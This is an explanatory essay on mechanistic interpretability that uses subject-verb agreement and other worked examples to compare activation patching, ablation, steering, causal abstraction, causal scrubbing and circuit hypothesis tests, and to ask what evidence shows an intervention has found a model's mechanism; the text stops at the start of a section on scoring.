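# Does an Intervention Find the Mechanism? Separating Mechanistic Evidence in Interpretability from Robustness, Generality and Equivalence to Fine-Tuning

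## What can an intervention on a model's activations show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its answers. Its main experimental tool is the intervention. A researcher changes some of the network's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, and observes the effect on the output. The weights, which were set by training, stay the same. If a language model that was about to continue a sentence with "is" switches to "are", the intervention affected the output. Researchers have taken such successes to show that they found the model's own mechanism, that their method is dependable, and that an intervention can substitute for further training. These are different claims, and a single experiment rarely supports all of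 them.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-1b, an open model built for research, has sixteen layers and uses vectors with 2,048 entries. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector at each token position, producing a running total called the residual stream. Any vector the network computes along the way, whether the running total or an update, is an activation.

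Two kinds of component produce the updates. An attention head moves information between positions: at a given token it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds in a mixture of what it extracts from them, in proportion to the weights. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there; its individual units are neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a plain sum. If $h_0$ is a token's initial vector, its state after layer $\ell$ is

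$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

At the top of the stack, an output matrix turns the state at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable. Because the updates are added together, a researcher can replace one with another. Everything higher in the stack then recomputes from the altered state.

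Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Only attention can carry the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, described the route they expected before looking for it. In their account, the noun's vector carries a marker of number, and a head at the final token gives the subject a high weight and copies the marker over. The marker then overlaps with the output vectors of verbs with the right number, which raises their logits. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found something close to this route in Pythia-1b, where ten neurons at the subject,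 one attention head (L13 H7 in their labelling) and eight neurons at the final token account for most of the agreement behaviour.

### Patching one activation

The usual way to test an explanation like that is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a practical recipe, which applies to agreement as follows.

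1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the property of interest and have the same number of tokens. Here the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record how strongly it prefers "are" or "is".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place (say, the output of a single head at "cabinet") with the saved one.
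5. Measure how far the preference has moved towards the clean run, then repeat for other places.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. "Key" and "keys" differ almost only in number, so a component that represents only that the text is English, or that a verb comes next, has nearly the same activation in both runs. Swapping it changes almost nothing. A positive result therefore applies only to the difference between these two prompts, not to everything the model needs to produce a verb.

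A common measure of preference is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "are" about twenty times the probability of "is". Recovery then places the patched run on a scale between the two unpatched ones:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of 29 languages, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used this formula to score attention heads one at a time in each language that inflects its verbs.

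Suppose the clean run scores +3 and the corrupted run scores −2. If patching one head raises the corrupted run's score to +1.5, recovery is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7. If patching another head raises it only to −1.9, recovery is 0.02, and that head hardly matters for this contrast. But a patch that only destroyed the model's information about grammatical number, leaving "is" and "are" tied at a score of 0, would have a recovery of 0.4 without transferring any information about the plural. This is one reason the choice of metric matters. Barez and colleagues point out that recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In one of Solinsky and Pakhomov's experiments on Gemma-2-2b, swapping a single feature moved their verb-preference score 1.10 times the distance to the target.

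Where the patch goes matters too. Copying the entire residual stream at "keys" before the first layer amounts to retyping the word, so recovery is 1 by construction and nobody has learned anything. The same holds for the entire stream at "cabinet" after the last layer. The informative patches lie in between, or take smaller pieces. Subspace patching goes smallest: it copies only the part of a state that lies along one or a few directions. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the corrupted state $h$ becomes

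$$h + (u \cdot h_{\text{clean}} - u \cdot h)\,u$$

and everything at right angles to $u$ stays as it was. Yao and colleagues compared the two scales on their head. Patching its whole output gave a recovery of 68 per cent. Patching one direction out of 256, which they found with a learned search called distributed alignment search (DAS), gave 71 per cent, and patching the other 255 gave about −3 per cent.

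### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. It tests sufficiency, meaning whether that one activation is enough to restore the preference for "are" when the rest of the run still starts from the singular prompt. Noising copies the singular activation into the plural run. It tests necessity, meaning whether the model still prefers "are" without the original activation.

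The two look like mirror images, and Heimersheim and Nanda think the difference between them is underrated. They explain it with logic gates. Suppose two heads, A and B, can each bring the plural marker to the last token. Under OR wiring either head is enough to produce "are"; under AND wiring the output needs both. With the same constructed values as before, patching head A alone gives:

| Wiring | Denoising A | Noising A |
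|---|---|---|
| OR | −2 becomes +3: full recovery | +3 stays +3: no loss |
| AND | −2 stays −2: no recovery | +3 becomes −2: total loss |

A researcher who only denoised would dismiss both heads in the AND case, and one who only noised would dismiss both in the OR case. In real transformers, heads that depend on earlier heads behave like AND gates, while backup heads, which take over part of the main head's work when a researcher disables it, behave roughly like OR gates.

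Depth adds another asymmetry, because an activation saved from a late layer of the clean run already contains the results of the earlier layers. Restoring the output of L13 H7 at "cabinet" can therefore bring back "are" even while the ten neurons at the subject stay in their singular state, since the copied output already includes their clean-run contribution. Successful denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit and can miss most of its components.

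*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified single-block model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on the size of its value on the receiving input. Neither quantity bounds the other. For example, if a component has a value of 10 on plural subjects and 9 on singular ones, removing it would have a large effect, but patching in its value from the other input would have very little.

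How much the direction matters varies in practice. For the head in Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues measured nearly equal sufficiency (68 per cent) and necessity (67 per cent). They measured necessity by replacing the head's output with its average. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a larger difference in the smaller Pythia-70m. They looked for markers of number using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of features. Giving plural subjects the singular value of the strongest such feature moved verb preference 64 per cent of the way to the singular, while the opposite swap moved it 21 per cent of the way to the plural. For the strongest feature in Llama-3.1-8b, the imbalance was reversed, at 46 and 69 per cent respectively. Such discrepancies also occur outside grammar. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which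 concerns a network that takes in images of galaxies, noising and denoising agreed for one early block but disagreed for later ones, where noising any single block removed at most 3.6 per cent of the contrast.

### Ablation, steering and fine-tuning

Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), rather than with an activation from a matched prompt. Both kinds are less selective than patching because they delete all the information the activation carried, not just number. They are also more likely to push the model into states that never arise in normal use. For these reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations.

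A steering vector is a fixed vector $v$ that a researcher adds to an activation, turning $h$ into $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One simple way to compute $v$ is to subtract the average activation on singular sentences from the average on plural ones. Steering requires no second prompt once $v$ has been computed, so it can be used to control a model in regular use as well as to run experiments.

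Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. It is further training by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the model's error on new examples. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition. Where a weight matrix $W_0$ used to turn an input $x$ into $W_0x$, the layer now computes

$$W_0x + BAx$$

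with $A$ and $B$ two thin matrices. For a square matrix of side 2,048 and a rank of 8, this means training 32,768 numbers in place of some 4.2 million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, gives a ten-thousandfold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3. After training, engineers can fold the product $BA$ into $W_0$, and the model runs as fast as before; *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, describes this as part of standard LoRA. The change is then permanent, whereas an intervention lasts only as long as someone applies it.

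### Three claims from one result

Suppose a researcher alters an activation at the last token of "The key to the cabinet" and the model now prefers "are". The researcher might draw any of three conclusions. The first is that the intervention works through the model's own mechanism, meaning that the altered activation is part of the computation the unaltered model uses to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The second is that the method is robust and general, so its effect survives a change of wording, random seed, metric or strength and carries over to other constructions and other models. The third is that the intervention does the same thing as fine-tuning. For example, adding a plural vector might have the same effect as fine-tuning the model to write "The team are", as in British English.

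In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the strength of their wording and of the method behind them. In roughly half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, which seems fair, since a verb like "encodes" can mean several things.

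A real mechanism may not generalise across training runs, checkpoints or sentence types. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested tiny transformers trained on agreement. Blocking the attention link from verb to subject in one layer cut accuracy from about 99 per cent to about 50 per cent in three training runs. In a fourth, which differed only in its random seed, some of the information travelled through the other layer, so blocking that link did not have the same effect. Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15 carried number early in the training of Pythia-1b, but by step 18,000 L13 H7 had become the most important head. Agreement accuracy was 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end, so behaviour alone would hardly have revealed the change. The final circuit worked on relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia,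 but failed when the sentence had an extra adverb at the end. These results also don't show what fine-tuning would change, since gradient descent could teach the model "The team are" by altering a late MLP block and leaving L13 H7 alone.

The reverse case, a method that works everywhere and reveals no mechanism, is easy to build. The logit of a word is the dot product of its output vector with the final state. Call the output vectors $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$. Adding $\alpha(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$ to the final state, just before the output matrix, raises the logit difference by

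$$\alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}} \rVert^2$$

on every sentence and in every model with this kind of output stage. That is as robust as anyone could wish. It bypasses the whole process by which the model settled on a number, and it is a poor imitation of training as well, because a model fine-tuned on "The team are" should still write "The key is".

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a less artificial case. One feature in Pythia-70m strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of sentences like "The man that the dog sees". In ordinary runs, however, its value depended on whether the noun inside the clause ("dog") was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the later verb agree with "man". Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that steering shows a vector gives control over a behaviour, but that calling the vector one of the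 model's own variables takes further evidence. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines a single axis for agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and includes deliberately ungrammatical prompts. That breadth bears directly on generality but only indirectly on mechanism, so it does not supply the further evidence on its own.

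Equivalence to fine-tuning can also hold without mechanistic evidence, robustness or generality. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on British sentences, but only one bias vector is trained, a constant that some layer adds at every position. Adding the learned change to the original model as a steering vector, at the same place, reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly on any input. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the vector bypasses the circuit that picks "are" after "keys", and even if the preference for "are" disappears when "The team" becomes "The committee" (in which case the fine-tuned model has the same weakness). The argument doesn't extend to LoRA, which adds a term $BAx$ that changes with the input, unlike a fixed vector.

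## What evidence shows that an intervention has found the mechanism?

A single successful patch shows that changing one activation can change the output. It doesn't show what that activation represents, or whether the rest of the network would have produced the behaviour without it. To test a whole explanation, researchers remove every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, or swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is true, and check whether the behaviour persists.

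### Running a circuit on its own

A circuit is a subset of a model's components thought to perform a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and three criteria for judging it. The task was to identify an indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

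The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is working. Wang and colleagues switched off every other head by mean ablation, using averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Faithfulness then requires a small gap between the full model $M$ and the circuit:

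$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap between the circuit and the full model was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. That rules out explanations that lack an indispensable component, but it can't show whether backup components are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

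Completeness addresses this problem. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, removing $K$ should hurt the circuit and the full model about equally:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can solve the task, and an explanation includes only one. The explanation is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that sub-circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model can still solve the task with the other sub-circuit.

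Wang and colleagues tested only some of the subsets because there are far too many to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not make sense of most of them. The circuit is therefore faithful on average but not complete.

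Minimality guards against padding. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

The set $K$ is necessary because a backup head has little effect until the heads it backs up are removed. Every head in the circuit passed, but the test was lenient, since effects of around 1 per cent of the original logit difference were enough.

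Faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the full circuit, but removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while with an extra mention of "John" the share was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence about the 26 heads because, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

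### Predicting the result of a swap

Ablation shows which components matter but very little about what they compute. Causal abstraction tests claims about the computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) uses it as a single framework for describing activation patching, steering and several other methods. The researcher writes down a small causal model with human-readable variables and matches each variable to a place in the network. The test, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a prediction. The researcher patches a value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then compares the output with what the causal model predicts for the same swap.

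An artificial network that adds three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ is small enough to check by hand. The causal model under test first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. The network has two neurons with the values

$$h = (S + c,\; S - c)$$

and its output is the first of them. Take two inputs:

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | $S$ | $c$ | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 5) | 3 | 5 | (8, −2) | 8 |
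| Source (4, 2, 1) | 6 | 1 | (7, 5) | 7 |

If the base run receives the source's $S$, the causal model predicts an output of 6 + 5 = 11. Copying the first neuron from the source gives 7, copying the second leaves the output at 8, and copying both gives 7. No choice of neurons gives 11, because each neuron mixes $S$ with $c$. $S$ lies along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by (−1, 7), and the part of that difference along $u$ is (3, 3). Subspace patching along $u$ adds only this part, which changes the base state to (11, 1) and the output to 11, as predicted.

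A rival causal model first computes $b + c$ and then adds $a$. For the same pair of inputs, it predicts 1 + (2 + 1) = 4. Patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the state to (4, 2), and the network outputs 4. The prediction matches only because $b$ is 2 in both inputs. With (4, 3, 1) as the source, the rival predicts 5, but the patched network still outputs 4.

Researchers therefore use many pairs and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose output matches the prediction. With random digits from 0 to 9, the correct model scores 100 per cent along $u$. The rival scores 10 per cent along the other diagonal, because the two inputs have the same $b$ in one pair out of ten. No direction could match the rival's predictions on every pair, because the hidden state contains $a + b$ and never $b$ by itself.

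In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of early causal abstraction work. Researchers had to guess which alignment between variables and activations to test, and a wrong guess could miss a structure that was there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces part of the guessing with training. It starts from arbitrary directions, performs swaps on training pairs, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in the search.

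Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* applied a variant, Boundless DAS, to the language model Alpaca as it decided whether an amount lay between two prices. Several procedures solve this task perfectly, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The researchers wrote down four candidate causal models, searched for each one's variables at several layers and token positions, and compared the resulting IIA on held-out examples.

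A low IIA is hard to interpret, since the causal model may be wrong or the search may have covered the wrong part of the network. A high IIA is more informative, because the causal model had to predict outputs that neither input produces by itself. It is still not conclusive, because a flexible search can inflate the score and a swap can produce the right output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

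### Scrambling what shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to test a complete explanation at once. The researcher draws the explanation as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. An algorithm then replaces every activation that the explanation allows it to replace.

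In Redwood Research's example, the input is a list of three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks the second, and component D combines them with "or". Component C and the third number supposedly don't matter. To scrub a run on (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D should be "true", so it picks a random input for which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4), and uses that as the new reference for D.
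2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "true". It picks another random input whose first number exceeds 3, perhaps (4, 1, 9), to supply A.
3. B should be "false", so it picks yet another input whose second number is 3 or less.
4. C can take its activation from any input at all. So can the parts of A's and B's own inputs that supposedly don't matter, such as the third number.
5. It computes the output from this patchwork, then repeats the procedure with many other inputs and compares the average loss (the model's prediction error) with the original loss.

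If the explanation is right, the patchwork should work as well as the original. If A actually depended on the third number, random third numbers would disrupt it.

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it more closely tests what "this head doesn't matter" normally means, which is that the parts of the head's output that vary with the input are irrelevant. Resampling replaces the head's output with its real output on another, randomly chosen input. This removes the link to the current input but keeps the usual size and spread of the values. Zero and mean ablation also change the size and spread, so they partly test a different network.

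The first test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood Research had already worked out an explanation by hand, in which two heads check that the counts match and that the string opens correctly, while a third checks the nesting. Versions of the explanation that detailed only one of these checks recovered 88 and 84 per cent of the model's performance, while a version that detailed both recovered 72 per cent. Even these figures are generous, because zero per cent is set at the model's loss on shuffled labels, and a model this confident does much worse on shuffled labels than guessing would.

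The second case concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier, an induction head at a later "Durs" looks back to the "ley" that followed it last time and makes "ley" a more likely prediction. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head looks for a recorded token that matches the current one. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tested this account in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. Completely randomising the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the test measured how much of that 0.053 increase an explanation could recover. Queries and keys determine where an attention head looks, and values determine what it copies. The researchers scrubbed these separately and then together.

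| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account looks poor as a whole, even though its individual parts look reasonable. The researchers also preferred the last explanation to the one that scored 91 per cent, because the last one makes more specific claims about the first layer. The score can't be the only criterion, since an explanation that treats everything as relevant permits no replacements and therefore scores 100 per cent.

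Variengien, who had co-written the indirect-object study, later scrubbed that circuit too. The scrubbed model kept 50 per cent of the logit difference when the MLP blocks could work normally, and 22 per cent under stricter limits on how the heads could interact. The corresponding faithfulness score had been 87 per cent. Variengien suggests that the results differ because resampling does more damage than mean ablation in this case, and because scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the earlier test removed whole heads. The measurements were also very noisy, with standard deviations larger than the averages. Variengien concluded that the explanation is worse than one would expect from the faithfulness score, but not bad enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims. That seems about right, since the 26 heads account for much of the behaviour, and many other paths contribute in ways that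 nobody has described briefly.

Causal scrubbing can also pass false explanations. If two features always occur together in the data, swapping activations between inputs that share one feature preserves the other, so the test can't show which one the model uses. An explanation can also score too well because it leaves out parts of the model. For example, some heads suppress a heuristic that isn't always reliable. On inputs where the heuristic works, these heads only lower performance, so ignoring them makes the heuristic seem to explain more of the performance than it does.

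One of the method's creators wrote in a later review, posted under the original article, that its main contribution had been negative results, which had helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability. In the reviewer's view, no one has yet given a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Someone pointed out in reply that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test. Together, these remarks suggest that the test is strict but possible to pass.

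### How much error is too much?

Whether 87 per cent is good depends on what it is compared with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with statistical tests. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal in some respect and checks for evidence against that assumption.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, an ideal circuit should win about as often as it loses:

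$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the intact model's. If it does, some relevant information remains outside the circuit. The minimality test removes one connection at a time. Since nobody knows in advance which connections are useless, Shi and colleagues add random ones to the circuit, assume that those are useless, and measure how much difference removing them makes. Removing a connection that belongs in the circuit should make a bigger difference.

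They tested two circuits that engineers had hard-coded into networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | fail | fail | pass |

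The results for the hard-coded circuits matter most for trusting the tests, because the right answer is known for those circuits. Failures need more careful interpretation, since a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail the equivalence test, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Because the starting assumption is that the circuit is ideal, a pass means only that there was not enough evidence to reject it, which is more likely with few examples.

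The indirect-object circuit's failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head mattered after some well-chosen set of other heads was removed. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, and backups make many such connections look useless. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference. Still, they stress that the discovered circuits are far from random subsets of the network. They also provide more lenient tests that compare a circuit with randomly drawn ones to measure how much better than chance it is.

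All of these tests look mainly at the final output. A proposed algorithm could predict the output correctly and still be wrong about the steps in between. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, treat the network and its explanation as two programs with the same number of steps and compare them throughout. They need two translators. An abstraction function $\alpha$ reads a symbol, such as "plural", from an activation. A concretisation function $\gamma$ goes the other way and produces an activation for "plural". Their four main axioms combine two choices:

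| | Compare the symbols inside | Compare the final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the explanation | Given the network's own previous state, does the step yield the symbol that $\alpha$ reads from the network's next state? | Translate the step's result with $\gamma$, insert it into the network, and let the network finish. Is the output the same? |
| All steps up to that point | Does the explanation, run from the start, yield the symbol that $\alpha$ reads from the network? | Translate its result with $\gamma$, insert it, and let the network finish. Is the output the same? |

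Each equality must hold on at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs. This is easy to check, because counting violations needs no labelled data and standard statistics gives a confidence interval. For example, if 1,000 random test inputs produce no violation, $\epsilon$ is below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The bottom row is there because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the chain could be wrong on up to 50 per cent. With twenty steps it could be wrong on every input, so the individual checks would not guarantee that the chain is ever right. The standard account of induction heads failed in a similar way.

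Palumbo and colleagues argue that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing are both incomplete tests. IIA, the measure used in causal abstraction, compares outputs and doesn't directly check that the internal representations match, and causal scrubbing has no function that maps activations to symbols. Replacing an activation with one translated from a symbol is a demanding test because the new activation contains only what the explanation specifies. If the network still gives the same answer, that answer did not depend on anything else in the original activation.

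Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to two explanations and report that both satisfy them. One is a known explanation of a network for modular addition. The other is a new explanation of a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables have a solution. Their analysis suggests that the transformer first parses the clauses and then effectively tries out the possible assignments. But both networks are small and do a single well-defined task, and writing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for every step of a large language model would be far harder. They also regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

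### Comparing the methods

Each test so far evaluates a single explanation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares the methods for finding explanations, using four tasks and five models. Its track for locating circuits scores a method by how faithful its circuits are across a range of sizes, so a method can't do well just by including most of the network. In the track for locating variables, a method selects a place in the model and a way of dividing the activation there into features. The benchmark then changes the relevant feature and checks whether the output changes as it should.

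The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates each component's importance from gradients, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. DAS was the best method for finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This negative result is useful because many researchers had hoped that such features would be the model's natural units. However, the comparison somewhat favours DAS, because it trains on labelled swaps much like the ones that determine the score, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about the task.

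*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on both tracks of an open competition. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. On the variable track, methods that used non-linear functions during training improved results substantially. A better score on that track is evidence of better control over the variable, but it is less clearly evidence of a better description of the network, since a more flexible function can also fit structure that the network never uses.

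### What a passed test leaves open

Every test rules out some explanations and leaves others possible. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which ones, using three ideas from causal inference. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the researcher can use to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that would all produce the same measurements. Joshi and colleagues annotated 50 papers and found that most did not state an estimand.

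For the attention head that carries the subject's number in Pythia-1b, the estimand might be the average change in the logit difference between "are" and "is" when the head's output is replaced with its output from a plural sentence. The intervention class is then swaps between matched singular and plural sentences. At least two explanations fit a positive result. The head may deliver the subject's number, which later layers turn into a verb form, or it may only promote the word "are". More swaps with the same measurement cannot distinguish these explanations, but also measuring the logit difference between "have" and "has" could, because a head that only promotes "are" should have little effect on that difference.

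*Identifiability* is the technical term for the absence of this kind of ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard statistical definition, in which different hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ must predict different distributions of data:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

It applies the same requirement to causal questions, so the available observations or interventions must determine a single answer. Joshi and colleagues set a slightly weaker requirement, that the evidence determine the answer up to a stated equivalence class. This is more realistic because quite different circuits can pass the same tests.

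They also sort claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is association, such as whether a classifier can read "plural" from the activation. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes the verb on average. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a particular case, such as whether a model that wrote "is" in this sentence would have written "are" if its internal representation of the subject's number had been different.

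Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Patching supports the claim "changing this head's output changes the verb on these prompts", but not "this head is the agreement mechanism", which implies that the head is necessary and that nothing else could do its job. Evaluating a counterfactual in Pearl's scheme also requires inferring the hidden circumstances of the actual case, changing the variable, and working out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. Patching makes the change but doesn't supply a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed.

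A transformer's logits follow exactly from the prompt and the weights, with no hidden circumstances, so rerunning a prompt with one activation changed seems to give the true answer about that activation's effect on that prompt. It doesn't settle questions about concepts, because a patch replaces a vector, and the run doesn't guarantee that the new vector differs from the old one only in grammatical number. Joshi and colleagues draw the line between interventional and counterfactual evidence inconsistently. Their annotation guide puts causal scrubbing on the top, counterfactual rung and interchange interventions on the middle one, but their checklist for researchers lists interchange interventions as counterfactual.

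A more practical objection is that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues take this seriously and list some successes: concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, steering vectors can make a model refuse requests, and simple classifiers on activations can predict whether a statement is true. Some researchers go further and propose judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. The Redwood Research reviewer similarly recommended measuring performance on such tasks instead of faithfulness.

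Success on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar prompts, and classifiers can break down when the data changes. Joshi and colleagues accept that limited success may be good enough for exploration, but they argue that when safety depends on the result, people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working. Identifiability helps by showing which assumption to check. For instance, if sentiment and topic always varied together in the training data, a "sentiment" direction may well be partly a topic direction, and researchers should look for failures on text where the two don't vary together.

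This reply is better at explaining failures than at guaranteeing that a method will work. Identifiability results hold only under their own assumptions, which are hard to verify in a large language model, and Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their approach predicts failures in advance. An engineer who needs a working filter might reasonably spend the effort on testing it with more varied inputs instead. But the practical objection concerns whether a method is useful, which is a separate question from whether it has found the mechanism. A steering vector that produced refusals on every prompt tested would be very useful, but the unsteered model might still produce refusals through a different mechanism.

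## Does the score measure the network or the method?

Faithfulness, IIA and recovery scores depend partly on the researchers' choice of prompts, metric, kind of ablation and sometimes training procedure, though researchers read them as facts about a network. To interpret a score, a reader needs its exact definition and a reference value from an intervention that involves no training. It also matters what score the same method gives on a random network, whether another reasonable metric gives a similar answer, and how large the sampling error is.

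### How a part can do more than the whole

Copying one learned direction of a state often changes the output more than copying the entire state, even though the entire state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, worked out when this happens and how much of it comes from the training.

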